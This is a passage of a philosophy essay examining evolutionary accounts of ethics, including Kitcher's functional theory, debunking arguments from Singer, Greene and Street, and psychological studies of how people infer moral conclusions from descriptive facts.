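The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who learns why she has an evolved tendency can still ask whether to act on it or resist it. She can ask the same question about a norm after learning what its function was.

Kitcher would answer that people have a reason to care about the function of ethics because they have the problem that ethics solves. He gives the same reply to *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue* (Mantzavinos 2012), in which a fictional student accuses him of hiding a value judgement in the word "function". Kitcher says that life in a band full of altruism failures would interfere with almost anyone's aims, whatever they were. Someone unaffected would be abnormal in the way that a person with type 1 diabetes is. Kitcher doesn't mind if critics call this a normative claim, because scientists can establish it by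 observation, just as they established that people normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes.

That reply does support advice of the form "if you want to pursue your aims in peace, support rules that reduce conflict", and nearly everyone wants to pursue their aims in peace. But their reason to follow this advice comes from the problem they face now, and they would have the same reason if moral rules had first arisen for some other purpose.

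The reply also works less well against people who can gain by breaking the rules. One example Kitcher discusses is Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever he can do so safely. If the knave objects to a particular code, Kitcher invites him to join the discussion about improving it. If the knave rejects ethics altogether, Kitcher asks what he would put in its place, since our ancestors without it lived in small, tense groups. This is a strong argument against abolishing morality for everyone, but the knave wants other people to keep the rules while he secretly breaks them.

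Sterelny and Fraser concede that acting morally is sometimes against a person's interests. They think selection gave people moral feelings that people cannot switch off even when doing so would benefit them. If they are right, true knaves should be rare, but their rarity would not show that a knave is making a mistake.

### Cooperation in oppression and war

People also cooperate to run slave plantations and raid their neighbours. Widespread praise for cooperation doesn't help exclude these cases, since raiders praise one another's loyalty and courage.

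An oppressive code might meet Sterelny and Fraser's standard. In a hypothetical society of 100 people, an equal code gives each person 10 units of goods, or 1,000 in all. A slave code gives 60 free people 15 units each and 40 slaves 3 each, or 1,020 in all. The slave code produces more, and everyone has an incentive to continue under it, even the slaves, who would get nothing if they refused to work.

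Sterelny and Fraser could reply that this is unrealistic, because slaves run away, work slowly and rebel, and owners have to pay for guards. Oppression is often wasteful for these reasons, but slave societies have lasted for centuries. Sterelny and Fraser themselves describe some norms as levers for exploitation, and suggest that moral beliefs may have tracked cooperation less well in the first states, where elites had more control, than among earlier foragers. They could also insist that the gains be "appropriately distributed", as their definition does. But if a distribution is appropriate whenever it keeps people cooperating, the slave code may qualify. If it has to be fair in a stronger sense, the standard includes a moral value that does not come from facts about cooperation.

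Kitcher faces a similar choice. He says that a ruling elite that keeps order by force treats only the symptoms of altruism failure, like a doctor who gives painkillers for a parasitic infection. Buchanan replies that Kitcher switches between two functions. If the function of ethics is to avoid the social harm that altruism failures cause, such as fights and time spent making peace, then harsh rule that prevents fights may perform it well. If the function is to remedy the failures themselves, whether or not they cause such harm, then harsh rule fails, but Kitcher has to explain how ethics acquired that function, because assigning it to ethics already looks to Buchanan like a moral commitment.

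Kitcher answers that altruism failures interfere with so many activities that a group must address their cause. In a small band where everyone needed everyone else, this meant attending to the wishes of every member. Buchanan accepts that under those conditions, avoiding the harm from altruism failures would have amounted to remedying them, but he points out that the conditions no longer hold. A landowner with an army can ignore his labourers' wishes without suffering much himself.

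Outsiders raise the same problem. Kitcher suggests that people first extended some moral rules to strangers because bands that traded peacefully did well. This explains restraint towards people who have something to offer, but a band that can easily rob its neighbours may gain more by robbing them than by trading. Buchanan warns that a morality based on mutual advantage has no place for people who can neither help nor threaten anyone. The Nazis called such people "useless eaters". Buchanan regards human rights as a rejection of this kind of morality, because people have them simply by being human.

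### Why the original function should still count

The function of a practice can change. The earliest writing in Mesopotamia was mostly bookkeeping, but people don't judge novels by how well they keep accounts. Even if ethics began as a remedy for altruism failures, people today may reasonably want it to do something else.

Kitcher agrees that ethics has acquired new functions, but according to Buchanan he still treats the original one as primary. Kitcher's best argument is that the original problem still exists. People's altruism is still limited, and he describes modern inequalities as a larger version of the predicament the first bands faced. Buchanan doubts the comparison because a neglected member of a small band could stop helping with the hunt, whereas rich people today are good at protecting themselves from the anger of the poor.

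The original function also conflicts with later ones. A town with money for either a clinic or a music school has to choose between meeting basic needs and developing talent. Kitcher recognises this kind of conflict, and says that as human possibilities grew, attention shifted from everyone's wishes to the success of the talented. Someone who thinks the clinic should come first needs a reason other than the fact that people began meeting basic needs before they began developing talent.

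People may also value things in a moral code that have little to do with its function. Belief in a god who watches everyone may make people follow the rules more reliably. Buchanan argues that giving up a false belief of this kind can be moral progress, even if the code then works less well. Kitcher can point out that such beliefs also cause problems, as they did for Woolman, who had to argue with defenders of slavery about what the Bible permitted. But this reply addresses only the belief's effects, and Buchanan holds that its falsity matters too.

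### Whether the theory assumes equality

Hufendiek, citing a longer analysis by Müller, reads Kitcher as suggesting that remedying altruism failures is the relevant function of ethics because it was the original one. She argues that the phrase "the original function of ethics" combines a hypothesis about what early humans did with the value judgement that ethics is essentially a way for equals to remedy altruism failures together. If so, Kitcher's justification begins to look circular, because he uses the function to show that a change towards equality is progress, but relied on a belief in equality to identify that function.

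The history is also in dispute. Kitcher relies on anthropologists' accounts of hunter-gatherers, especially the !Kung, who work hard to keep anyone from becoming dominant. Buchanan replies that many small-scale societies treat women as inferior, and that a band may have listened more to its best hunters. The student in Mantzavinos's dialogue calls the story of equals agreeing on rules around a campfire "romanticism" and suggests that people may instead have imitated the rules of successful groups. Even if Kitcher's history is right, someone still has to decide that these discussions were the start of ethics and that later rules made by priests and kings were a distortion of it.

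Kitcher denies that his definition of an altruism failure assumes equality. It covers any failure to respond to another person's wishes and does not specify how much weight each person's wishes should get. He says early humans had to consider everyone because of the conditions they lived in. This answers the charge that his description of the problem is already egalitarian. But if equality was only a solution that suited small bands, the function of morality gives no reason to prefer it in a large society where rulers can keep the peace by force. To condemn those rulers, Kitcher needs to assume the value of equality, which he says he left out of the definition.

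Rottschaefer (2012) is sympathetic to Kitcher's project but argues that its account of progress implicitly relies on a prior idea of moral truth. Kitcher thinks no such idea is available, because he sees no way to check a moral code against moral facts that exist independently of human practice, as a physicist can check a theory with an instrument. He also thinks there are no moral experts, so people can only start from the code they have and try to solve its problems. He presents his ideas about what to do next as proposals for discussion, including his view of the good life and his rules for conducting the discussion. He asks only that the proposals fit together.

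Kitcher's best reply to the charge of circularity is that nobody can justify a moral code from outside all moral practice. If so, it is unfair to criticise him for failing to do it. But the reply also limits what the history of ethics can contribute. People can learn from it which problems rules have solved and which new ones they have caused, and use that knowledge in deciding what to change, but it cannot show that their decision should favour equality.

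A defender of hierarchy could propose that the function of ethics is to keep order and that elders should lead the discussion, and these proposals would fit together as well as Kitcher's do. Kitcher could object that a discussion led by elders excludes many of the people who have to live under the rules. That is a good objection, but it is a moral one, and it would be just as good if the first moral rules had come from a chief.

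## Using evolutionary origins to discredit moral beliefs

Kitcher looked to the origin of ethics for a standard that moral codes should meet, while other writers use the origin of a moral belief as a reason to give up the belief. For example, if people condemn sibling incest only because natural selection gave them an aversion to it, perhaps they should stop condemning it when it harms nobody.

This is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses its justification because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Suppose a thermometer in a bedroom is stuck at 20 degrees. Someone who learns this no longer has a reason to believe that the room is at 20 degrees, although it may be. The argument about incest has the same form:

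1. People believe that sibling incest is wrong because of some process, such as selection for avoiding inbreeding.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless people have other grounds for it.

Line 1 is empirical, but line 2 is only partly so. Researchers can find out what the process responds to, such as the risk to offspring, but whether that risk is what makes incest wrong is a moral question. If it is, a process that responds to the risk will often lead people to the right answer. The step to line 3 relies on a view about justification. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* explains that on externalist theories, beliefs may be unjustified just because the process that formed them is unreliable. On internalist theories, people may be justified in their beliefs until they find out that the process is unreliable.

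An evolutionary origin does not by itself make a belief unreliable. People who could tell when a lion was nearby probably lived longer than people who were often mistaken, so selection favoured fairly accurate beliefs about lions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may hold some moral beliefs partly because they have grasped a moral truth, which would be a better source than selection.

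Even a successful debunking argument would not show that incest is permissible, just as finding that a thermometer is broken does not show that its reading is wrong. Concluding that people should stop condemning incest requires a normative premise, such as the principle that people may do as they like unless there is a good reason against it.

### Harmless incest and runaway trolleys

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2005) rejects attempts to derive moral guidance from the direction of evolution. He challenges the use of moral intuitions as evidence. Critics of utilitarianism often describe a case in which it recommends something that seems plainly wrong, such as framing an innocent man to stop a mob from killing six others. Singer argues that if such intuitions are left over from our evolutionary history, it is unclear why a moral theory should have to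 agree with them.

One of Singer's examples is the story of the siblings who secretly have sex once, with contraception. Jonathan Haidt found that most people quickly call this wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or say the siblings might get hurt, though in the story they don't. Many eventually say something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's ..." Singer concludes that the intuition produced the judgement and the reasons came afterwards.

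This is good evidence about how people reach the judgement, but it does not show that the judgement is mistaken. People can often hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even when they cannot state the rule it breaks. Singer must therefore also explain what the intuition responds to, which he does for a different case.

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you are on a footbridge and can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger into the trolley's path. Most people say you should throw the switch but should not push the stranger.

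Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both answers. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means of saving the five, while throwing the switch does not use anyone this way. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop before reaching them only if it hits a large man lying on the loop. Throwing the switch then uses the man as a means too, yet most people still approve.

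The psychologist Joshua Greene asked instead what causes the two answers. He and his colleagues scanned the brains of people considering dozens of dilemmas. Cases of direct, personal violence produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and impersonal cases produced more in areas associated with reasoning. Greene proposed that an emotional reaction makes people refuse to push the stranger, while calmer reasoning about the number of deaths leads them to approve of flipping the switch.

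Singer also relied on a finding that people who approved of personal violence took longer to answer than those who disapproved (6.8 seconds on average, against 5.0), as if they had to overcome their emotions. But some of the cases posed little dilemma, such as whether to push a hated boss off a building, and people rejected the violence almost at once. Without those cases there was no reliable difference. Greene accepts that these response times don't support his theory, but he points to a later experiment in which a distracting task slowed down utilitarian answers but not others.

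Singer explains the alarm in evolutionary terms. For most of our history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved a strong emotional response to this kind of violence. People have been able to kill with a railway switch only for the past century or two, too short a time for such a response to evolve. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. He concludes that there is probably no morally relevant difference between the cases, and that it would be right to push the stranger. He accepts that Greene's data alone cannot prove this.

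### Which part of the argument does the work

The claim that the age of a method makes no moral difference is itself a moral judgement. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that judgements of this kind do all the work. He thinks the best version of Singer's and Greene's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The refusal to push the stranger is a response to how personal the violence is.
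2. How personal the violence is does not matter morally.
3. So the refusal is a response to something that does not matter morally, and we should not trust it.

Brain scans cannot establish line 2, as Singer and Greene both accept. Berker adds that anyone who has established lines 1 and 2 can leave out emotion, brain regions and evolutionary history without weakening the argument. He finds only bad arguments that do without line 2. One is that intuitions have no authority if they evolved, which would also count against the abilities people use in mathematics and science, since those presumably have an evolutionary basis too.

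He also doubts line 1. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. You can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although by pushing you would kill someone at close range. If many people agree with her, the refusal to push on the footbridge must be a response to something more specific than personal violence, and that more specific feature might matter morally. Finally, Berker points out that opponents of utilitarianism can likewise complain that adding up lives ignores something important, such as the fact that the person who dies gets nothing in return for the lives saved.

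In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he circulated as work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise but argues that scientific findings can still help support the conclusion. He gives the example of research showing that a defendant's race affects jurors' decisions in capital cases. Concluding from this that some of their decisions are unfair requires the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant. But someone who accepted that premise could still have believed that juries were fair until the research showed otherwise.

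Greene then describes an experiment in which separate groups judged four versions of the footbridge case:

| How the man ends up on the track | Participants who approved |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone beside him opens a trapdoor with a switch | 59% |
| Someone elsewhere opens the trapdoor with a switch | 63% |

Touch and distance made little difference, but approval was about twice as high when nobody pushed. Greene adds the moral premise that pushing in itself is irrelevant to whether the killing is acceptable, and concludes that people's judgements in these cases are at least somewhat unreliable. Many participants in such research would accept his premise. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), people who notice that physical force has influenced their judgement often reject the force as morally irrelevant.

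This is a good reply to the charge that science contributes nothing to the argument, since nobody could have discovered the size of the effect by reflection alone. But the evidence comes from a survey, and interpreting it requires neither brain scans nor evolutionary history. Greene accepts that his argument doesn't depend on neuroscience, but he says it does depend on his theory that people have two ways of making moral judgements, because the theory explains why utilitarian answers don't have the same fault. Utilitarians deliberately count the deaths and ignore how they come about.

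The experiment also doesn't show which judgements people should change. If pushing is irrelevant, they should treat the pole and the nearby trapdoor alike, but they could either approve of both or condemn both. Cushman and Greene quote one participant who felt "fooled" because causing a death by pulling a line had seemed more passive. That participant seems to have been too lenient about the line, rather than too harsh about pushing. Greene also acknowledges that people's judgements depend on whether a death is a means or a side effect, which many philosophers think matters morally. Pushing therefore only partly explains people's reluctance on the footbridge.

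Evolution has a larger role in Greene's other example, a half-brother and half-sister in Britain who met as adults and fell in love. He asks readers to suppose that both have been sterilized. He argues that if people oppose such relationships because incest led to genetic disease among our ancestors, their repulsion should not count against a relationship without that danger. He concludes that if the relationship does no harm overall, and nobody can justify condemning it except by intuition, we have no reason to believe it is wrong.

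The history of the feeling is useful evidence here. A feeling that nobody can explain might be a response to something important that nobody has yet put into words. An evolutionary explanation makes this less likely by identifying what the feeling responds to, but only if the explanation is correct. Greene says that for his purposes it does not matter whether science has established the explanation, though it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to think of the couple. In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) argues that selection against an act does not explain a norm against it. If he is right, the first premise of many debunking arguments fails.

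### Intuitions fitted to past conditions

Greene's argument about the couple relies on a change in conditions, since reliable contraception did not exist when the aversion evolved. Greene (2014) generalises the point in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* by comparing the mind to a camera, with quick intuitions as its automatic settings and conscious reasoning as its manual mode. Automatic responses can work well only if genes, culture or personal experience have supplied the information they need. Greene therefore thinks it would be "a cognitive miracle" if people had reliable instincts about unfamiliar moral problems, and he argues that they should rely more on reasoning when they face one.

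Unfamiliar problems are hard to identify. Greene defines them as problems for which people have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. In lecture slides on moral psychology, the philosopher Butterfill objects that nobody can tell what experience is inadequate without knowing how automatic responses work. He also notes that fast processes can give correct answers in some unfamiliar cases. For example, people can see a walking figure in a few moving points of light, though their ancestors never saw such a display. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) also questions whether moral problems can be classified as unfamiliar at all.

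In the trolley cases, Singer treats pushing someone to his death as an ancient kind of violence and killing with a switch as a new kind. If people should distrust their reactions to new things, they should distrust their calm about the switch at least as much as their alarm about the push. An officer who launches a missile at a distant house may feel less than he would if he killed the family by hand, and his weaker reaction could be the mistaken one. Greene could answer that the footbridge case is unfamiliar too, because in real life pushing someone off a bridge almost never saves five others. But then the argument depends on how one describes the case, and evolutionary theory doesn't determine which description to use.

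Writers often say that an intuition "misfires" in modern conditions. In *Is Deontology A Heuristic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2013) suggests that deontological thinking, which treats some acts as wrong even when they would have better results, may be a mental shortcut that "generally works well, but that also misfires". "Misfires" can mean that the shortcut fails to raise fitness or that it fails to give the right answer to a moral question.

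A response can fail biologically without failing morally, or the reverse. Love for an adopted child may misfire biologically, but it is not a moral mistake. A raider who feels no pity for the people of the next valley may be responding just as selection shaped his ancestors to respond, but his lack of pity is still a moral failing, and it would have been one in the Stone Age too.

An intuition can fail biologically or morally, but only moral failure is relevant to ethics. Greene recognises the difference when he says that if people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, at least one person's intuitions must be going astray "from a moral perspective, if not from a biological perspective". But evidence that conditions have changed directly shows only that a response may no longer raise fitness. To show that it now gives the wrong moral answer, one has to explain what made its old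 answers right and why that reason no longer applies.

This is possible for incest, because the risk to children does not arise for a couple who cannot conceive. It is harder for the footbridge case. If pushing a man to his death was wrong in the past because of what it did to him, that reason still applies today.

### Applying the argument to every moral belief

If evolution discredits the refusal to push the stranger, it may also discredit the belief that five deaths are worse than one. Singer thinks this belief does not seem to be an outcome of our evolutionary past. He cites Hume's observation that people have no natural love of mankind as such, and explains that selection would have done little to favor concern for strangers merely as members of the species. He compares the belief to the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's, which the Victorian philosopher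 Henry Sidgwick thought reason could grasp directly.

Berker doubts that any of our intuitions escaped the influence of evolution. Guy Kahane developed the objection in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), arguing that writers who debunk only the beliefs they oppose may end up debunking all evaluative beliefs, including their own. Utilitarians need to know what is good or bad for people, and they usually say that pain is bad. This belief has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that did not mind injury would have been less likely to survive. If such an explanation is enough to discredit a belief, utilitarians no longer have a reason to think five deaths are worse than one.

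Bartle (2022) argues in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that evolution usually shapes moral judgements through quick intuitions, but that people's knowledge that pain is bad is an exception this does not explain. This is plausible for one's own pain, because anyone who burns a hand seems to learn that the pain is bad by feeling it. But utilitarians also have to show that a stranger's pain counts as much as their own, and people do not learn that by feeling pain.

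Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later defended this impartial principle by arguing that natural selection cannot explain why people believe it. Cofnas replies that evolutionary accounts of moral beliefs are speculative and describe only how a belief could have arisen. If such an account is not enough to discredit a belief, Singer cannot use one against the intuitions he rejects. If it is enough, his opponents can discredit impartial concern in the same way, and Cofnas offers a possible account of how people came to believe in it. This objection is weaker if some accounts have much better evidence than others, but Singer would then have to compare the evidence for the account of each belief.

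The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that the argument applies to every evaluative belief and uses it against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she says that evolution has "thoroughly saturated" our evaluative judgements, and asks realists how its influence is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, our beliefs could be largely true only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could reply that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths, but Street thinks the truth adds nothing to the explanation, because parents who believe they ought to feed their children will feed them, and so leave more descendants, whether or not the belief is true. She rejects realism rather than concluding that people know nothing about right and wrong. In her view, moral truths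 depend on people's own evaluative attitudes, so evolution could shape those attitudes without leading people away from the truth.

Street's argument applies equally to the condemnation of incest and of torture, so it gives no one a reason to stop condemning incest in particular. Someone who wants to drop one belief and keep the other has to find a difference between them. The obvious difference is that torture always hurts someone, which is a moral reason and does not depend on where either belief came from.

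### Debunking the trend towards liberal values

People who debunk taboos usually appeal to freedom and the prevention of harm. Greene, for instance, invokes a presumption in favour of individual freedom when discussing the couple. These values have a history too, and one can ask whether the causes that produced them had anything to do with moral truth.

The philosopher Michael Huemer points out that many different societies have moved towards liberal values, and argues that the best explanation is that people have come to recognise that those values are objectively correct. Cofnas proposes an explanation that doesn't require moral truths. He argues that many people favour liberal values because they benefit from them. As societies grow richer, they also become better at suppressing violence and create conditions in which people empathise more easily, which encourages liberalism. Cofnas argues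 that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, and that moral beliefs based on empathy are themselves open to an evolutionary debunking argument.

If Cofnas's explanation is right, it removes one argument for realism. He does not claim that it disproves realism, since he says the trend by itself supports neither side. His explanation also shows that people who discredit moral beliefs by pointing to their evolutionary origins can have the same method used against them. If a reformer says that people condemn something only because of evolved disgust, an opponent can reply that the reformer permits it only because of evolved empathy.

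The reformer can reply that self-interest and empathy sometimes help people see what matters. Enslaved people had a strong interest in ending slavery, but they also knew better than anyone what it was like. Empathy can make people notice suffering they had ignored, though it can also make them favour a child they have seen in a photograph over a thousand they have not. Whether empathy leads people towards the right answer therefore depends on whether suffering matters and whether each person's suffering matters equally. These are moral questions, which Cofnas's history of liberal values cannot settle.

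## How readers draw moral conclusions from descriptive findings

Cofnas endorses no moral view in his history of liberal values, but a reader could still take it as a reason to think less of those values. Readers may add moral conclusions of their own even when a writer defines every term and states every premise. Psychologists have studied several habits that could lead them to do this. People may approve of an act because it seems natural, for example because genes influence it. They may excuse someone because something outside his control seems to have caused his act. And they may think people ought to do something because most people do.

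These habits can occur separately. A juror who thinks a man inherited his violent temper may blame him less and still think violence is wrong. People may think driving to work is fine because everyone does it, without thinking it is natural. Some psychologists use "naturalistic fallacy" to mean the belief that whatever is natural is acceptable, and others use it to mean any moral conclusion that a reader draws from research findings.

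### Genetic and evolutionary explanations of behaviour

In *Exploring the Effects of the Naturalistic Fallacy*, Ismail, Martens and colleagues (2012) gave people different explanations of why humans kill bugs. Those who read that the cause was genetic found killing bugs more acceptable than those who read that people learn to do it from experience, but they did not reliably kill more bugs. In a second study, people read explanations of why men are more promiscuous than women. Men who read the genetic explanation reported less interest in long-term commitment than men who read the other explanation or women who read either one.

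The subtitle's phrase "the Acceptability of Killing and Male Promiscuity" sounds more alarming than the results. The first result is about killing bugs, which most people already have little objection to. The second is about what men wanted for themselves, and a man can lose interest in commitment without deciding that promiscuity is right.

Comparing two explanations also can't show which of them changed people's minds. Suppose people who read neither explanation would rate bug-killing at 5 on a scale of acceptability. If readers of the genetic explanation rate it at 5 and readers of the other rate it at 4, only the other explanation changed people's ratings. To detect this, researchers need a third group that reads about something else.

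Dar-Nimrod, Heine and colleagues (2011), in *Do Scientific Theories Affect Men's Evaluations of Sex Crimes?*, tested the charge that evolutionary psychology gives men a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for sexual offences. Their first study used answers from 56 men at the University of British Columbia, who took what looked like a reading test. One group read that men can pass on more genes by having many partners and investing little in each. A second group read a social explanation, which traced differences in sexual behaviour to men's greater power and status. The control group read about obesity in pets. All the men then set bail, between $50 and $1,000, for a man who had tried to buy sex from an undercover policewoman.

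The second study, with 67 men, was about rape. One article described rape as a possible adaptive strategy, another attributed it to social norms such as the treatment of women as objects, and the control article was about relations between the sexes in old age. The men then read about Thomas, who forces himself on a woman during a date although she protests and tries to stop him. They rated his conduct and men's control over their sexual urges, and proposed a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

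| Article | Average bail (first study) | Men's control over their urges | Leniency towards sexual aggression | Typical prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | $301 | 4.21 | 3.80 | 5 months |
| Social | $462 | 5.36 | 3.01 | 2 years 3 months |
| Control | $267 | 4.60 | 3.60 | 4 months |

The sentence lengths are converted back from cube roots, which the researchers analysed to reduce the influence of a few very long sentences. The men who read the social explanation were significantly harsher than both other groups on every measure. The evolutionary article made no significant difference compared with the control. Which article the men had read accounted for 11 to 18 per cent of the variation in their answers.

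Dar-Nimrod and colleagues suggest that men already assume male sexual misconduct has some biological basis. Men would then learn nothing new from an evolutionary article, while a social one would contradict their assumption and make offenders seem more responsible. If so, the difference that Ismail and colleagues found may also have come partly from the explanation based on experience. But men may have formed this assumption from evolutionary theories they had read or heard about. The study measured only the immediate effect of one more article, so this remains possible.

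The groups were also too small to show that the evolutionary article had no effect. In the first study, its readers set bail $34 higher than the control group, but the margin of error is about $150 either way, so the article could have lowered bail by more than $100. In the second study, its readers were slightly more lenient than the control group and thought men had slightly less control, though neither difference was significant. Replications would need far more than about twenty men in each group and should include women and non-students.

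The answers about control suggest that readers excused the offender rather than approved of what he did. Once the researchers accounted for beliefs about control, the social article no longer had a significant effect on how the men rated sexual aggression. The same test for prison sentences was not significant. The men answered these questions in one sitting, so some may have decided that Thomas deserved blame and then judged that he had more control.

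Dar-Nimrod and colleagues cite earlier work by Monterosso and others in which people thought a crime more voluntary, and wanted a harsher punishment, if the offender had suffered abuse than if he had an inherited condition. This is odd, because nobody chooses either one. Genes may seem to leave a person less choice than experience does, although neither has to determine what someone does.

Courts may make the same distinction. Two California lawyers who had embezzled their clients' money both blamed alcohol, but only one cited a genetic predisposition to alcoholism. That lawyer kept his licence and the other lost it. The cases may have differed in other ways, so they don't show that the genetic evidence affected the outcome. Even if it did, the court was deciding how to treat a lawyer and didn't need to change its view of embezzlement.

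### From common to right

Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017), in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, told children aged 4 to 13, and some adults, about two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks. The groups differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the berries Glerks usually ate, though older children disapproved less. The result was similar whether the groups were competing or cooperating. Adults did not make the same judgements, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*.

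Children were also more tolerant if they had heard "This one listens to this kind of music" instead of "Hibbles listen to this kind of music". A statement about a group may suggest that the group has a rule, so children who hear one may be guessing at a rule that nobody mentioned. The review *Rethinking Norm Psychology* notes that children in research of this kind explained their disapproval with phrases such as "that's not allowed". A child who guesses that Hibbles forbid certain music has formed a belief about Hibbles, which may be true or false. If the child also thinks the unusual Hibble has done something bad, the child is judging him by that rule.

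*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants, who were told that various behaviours were common or uncommon. The researchers separately measured participants' own moral judgements and their beliefs about what others approve of, which psychologists call injunctive norms. Both changed in response to the information. It is reasonable for readers to guess that a society approves of a common behaviour, since people often do what their neighbours approve of, but readers who also revise their own moral judgements have gone from what people do to what they ought to do.

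Tworek and Cimpian (2016) investigated whether people move from "is" to "ought" because of how they explain familiar facts. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most would probably mention a quality of roses, such as their beauty. The history of the flower trade is a better explanation, but it comes to mind less easily. If roses themselves seem to explain the custom, people can come to see it as inevitable, and then as something they ought to follow.

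In one study, 122 American adults read short reports of common habits, for example that 94 per cent of Americans eat pizza. People who preferred to explain things by their inherent features were more likely to say that such habits were good or as they should be (a correlation of 0.30). Allowing for education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world hardly changed the result.

A second study, with 112 adults, compared common habits with uncommon ones, such as giving sweaters on Valentine's Day. A stronger preference for such explanations went with greater approval of the common habits but not the uncommon ones. The effect was small, with people who had a strong preference rating common habits about five points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than people who had a weak one. A preregistered replication with 168 people found the same pattern, but another study, in which the common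 habits were less common and the uncommon ones less rare, did not. Perhaps the effect depends on describing a habit as nearly universal, which is how writers often describe the condemnation of incest.

Tworek and Cimpian then ran two experiments that were meant to change how people explained things. In one, 132 adults completed a questionnaire full of statements that credited customs to marketing or historical accident, while 135 others completed one with no explanations. The first group later gave the common habits an average of 5.45 on a nine-point scale of approval, against 5.78 in the second group, a small difference of 0.27 standard deviations. In the other experiment, 48 children aged four to seven heard why certain customs exist. They were less inclined to think that brides ought to wear white, for instance, if they heard that people had copied a queen than if they heard that white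 is very bright. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations.

These experiments are about pizza, coffee and wedding dresses. Someone who says that Americans "should" eat pizza may mean only that she likes it, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong to refuse. Concluding that an act is immoral is a much larger step.

Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) included more serious conduct in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* and found that how common a behaviour was consistently influenced how moral people thought it was. In a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2017), Björn Lindström suggested that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time, for instance towards public goods. If people take their standards from what others do, a rise in cheating could make cheating seem more acceptable, which could lead to more of it.

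People seem less likely to judge a behaviour by how common it is when they already have a firm opinion about it. In the 2022 experiment *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants found behaviour more acceptable if many different people did it than if a few people did it repeatedly. The difference was significant only for behaviour that was neither good nor bad to begin with. A reader may well change her mind about eating dinner late if she learns that most people do it, but she is unlikely to decide that slavery was acceptable because it was once common.

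Surveys find the same association on a much larger scale. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight kinds of questionable behaviour, including tax cheating and casual sex. People tended to think a behaviour more justified if they thought it more common. In a 2025 study, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, the correlation between an act's perceived commonness and its perceived appropriateness reached 0.84 across 150 everyday situations. But these surveys can't show what causes the association. People avoid doing what others think inappropriate, so acts that seem wrong should be rarer even if nobody infers "right" from "common". People who cheat on their taxes may also excuse it by telling themselves that everyone does it, which would make them rate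 cheating as more common.

### Conclusions from described consequences

Readers also draw moral conclusions from what an act leads to, and this need not be a mistake. Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, told people about Ben, an anthropologist who works with a religious sect. Its members have scurvy because their religion limits the fruit and vegetables they eat. Ben can save them from vitamin C deficiency if he gets them to eat more of both. That sentence only describes what would happen, but readers can easily conclude that he should persuade them, because they already think scurvy is bad.

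In the first experiment, with 95 people, some participants also learned that the sect members had a life-threatening allergy to fruit and vegetables. These participants rated persuasion as much less morally right than the others did, by a little over one standard deviation. In the second, with 188 people, some learned that another food stopped the members' bodies from absorbing vitamin C. This also lowered ratings of persuasion, but by less. Neither piece of information significantly affected how right people thought it was for Ben to respect the sect's beliefs.

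People in these experiments reasoned well, because they supplied a moral premise that almost everyone accepts and withdrew their conclusion when it no longer followed. A reader who learns about inbreeding and concludes that siblings should not have children together may be doing the same, using the premise that it is wrong to risk a child's health. If so, she should be less troubled by a sibling couple who cannot conceive. If she condemns them just as strongly, she may have been relying on a rule against incest, much as people thought Ben should respect the sect's beliefs whatever happened to their health.

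### Reports of what people condemn

None of these experiments gave readers an evolutionary explanation of why people condemn an act. Ismail and colleagues and Dar-Nimrod and colleagues explained the acts themselves, such as rape and killing bugs. This matters because the same habit of thought can lead readers to opposite conclusions, depending on whether a scientist explains an act or people's disapproval of it.

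| Habit | If a scientist explains or counts the act | If a scientist explains or counts condemnation of the act |
|---|---|---|
| Approving what is natural | The act may seem more acceptable | Condemnation may seem right, and the act worse |
| Excusing what is caused | The person who did it may seem less to blame | People who condemn it may seem less to blame for doing so |
| Treating what is common as right | The act may seem more acceptable if many people do it | The act may seem worse if many people condemn it |

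An evolutionary explanation of rape might therefore make some readers more lenient, while one of the incest taboo might make them stricter. But explaining the taboo could also make readers more lenient, because someone who learns that condemnation of incest is left over from conditions that no longer exist may decide to ignore it, as Greene recommends in the case of the sterilised couple. To test this, researchers would have to give similar readers the same facts about the taboo, with and without an evolutionary explanation, and ask what they thought of incest.

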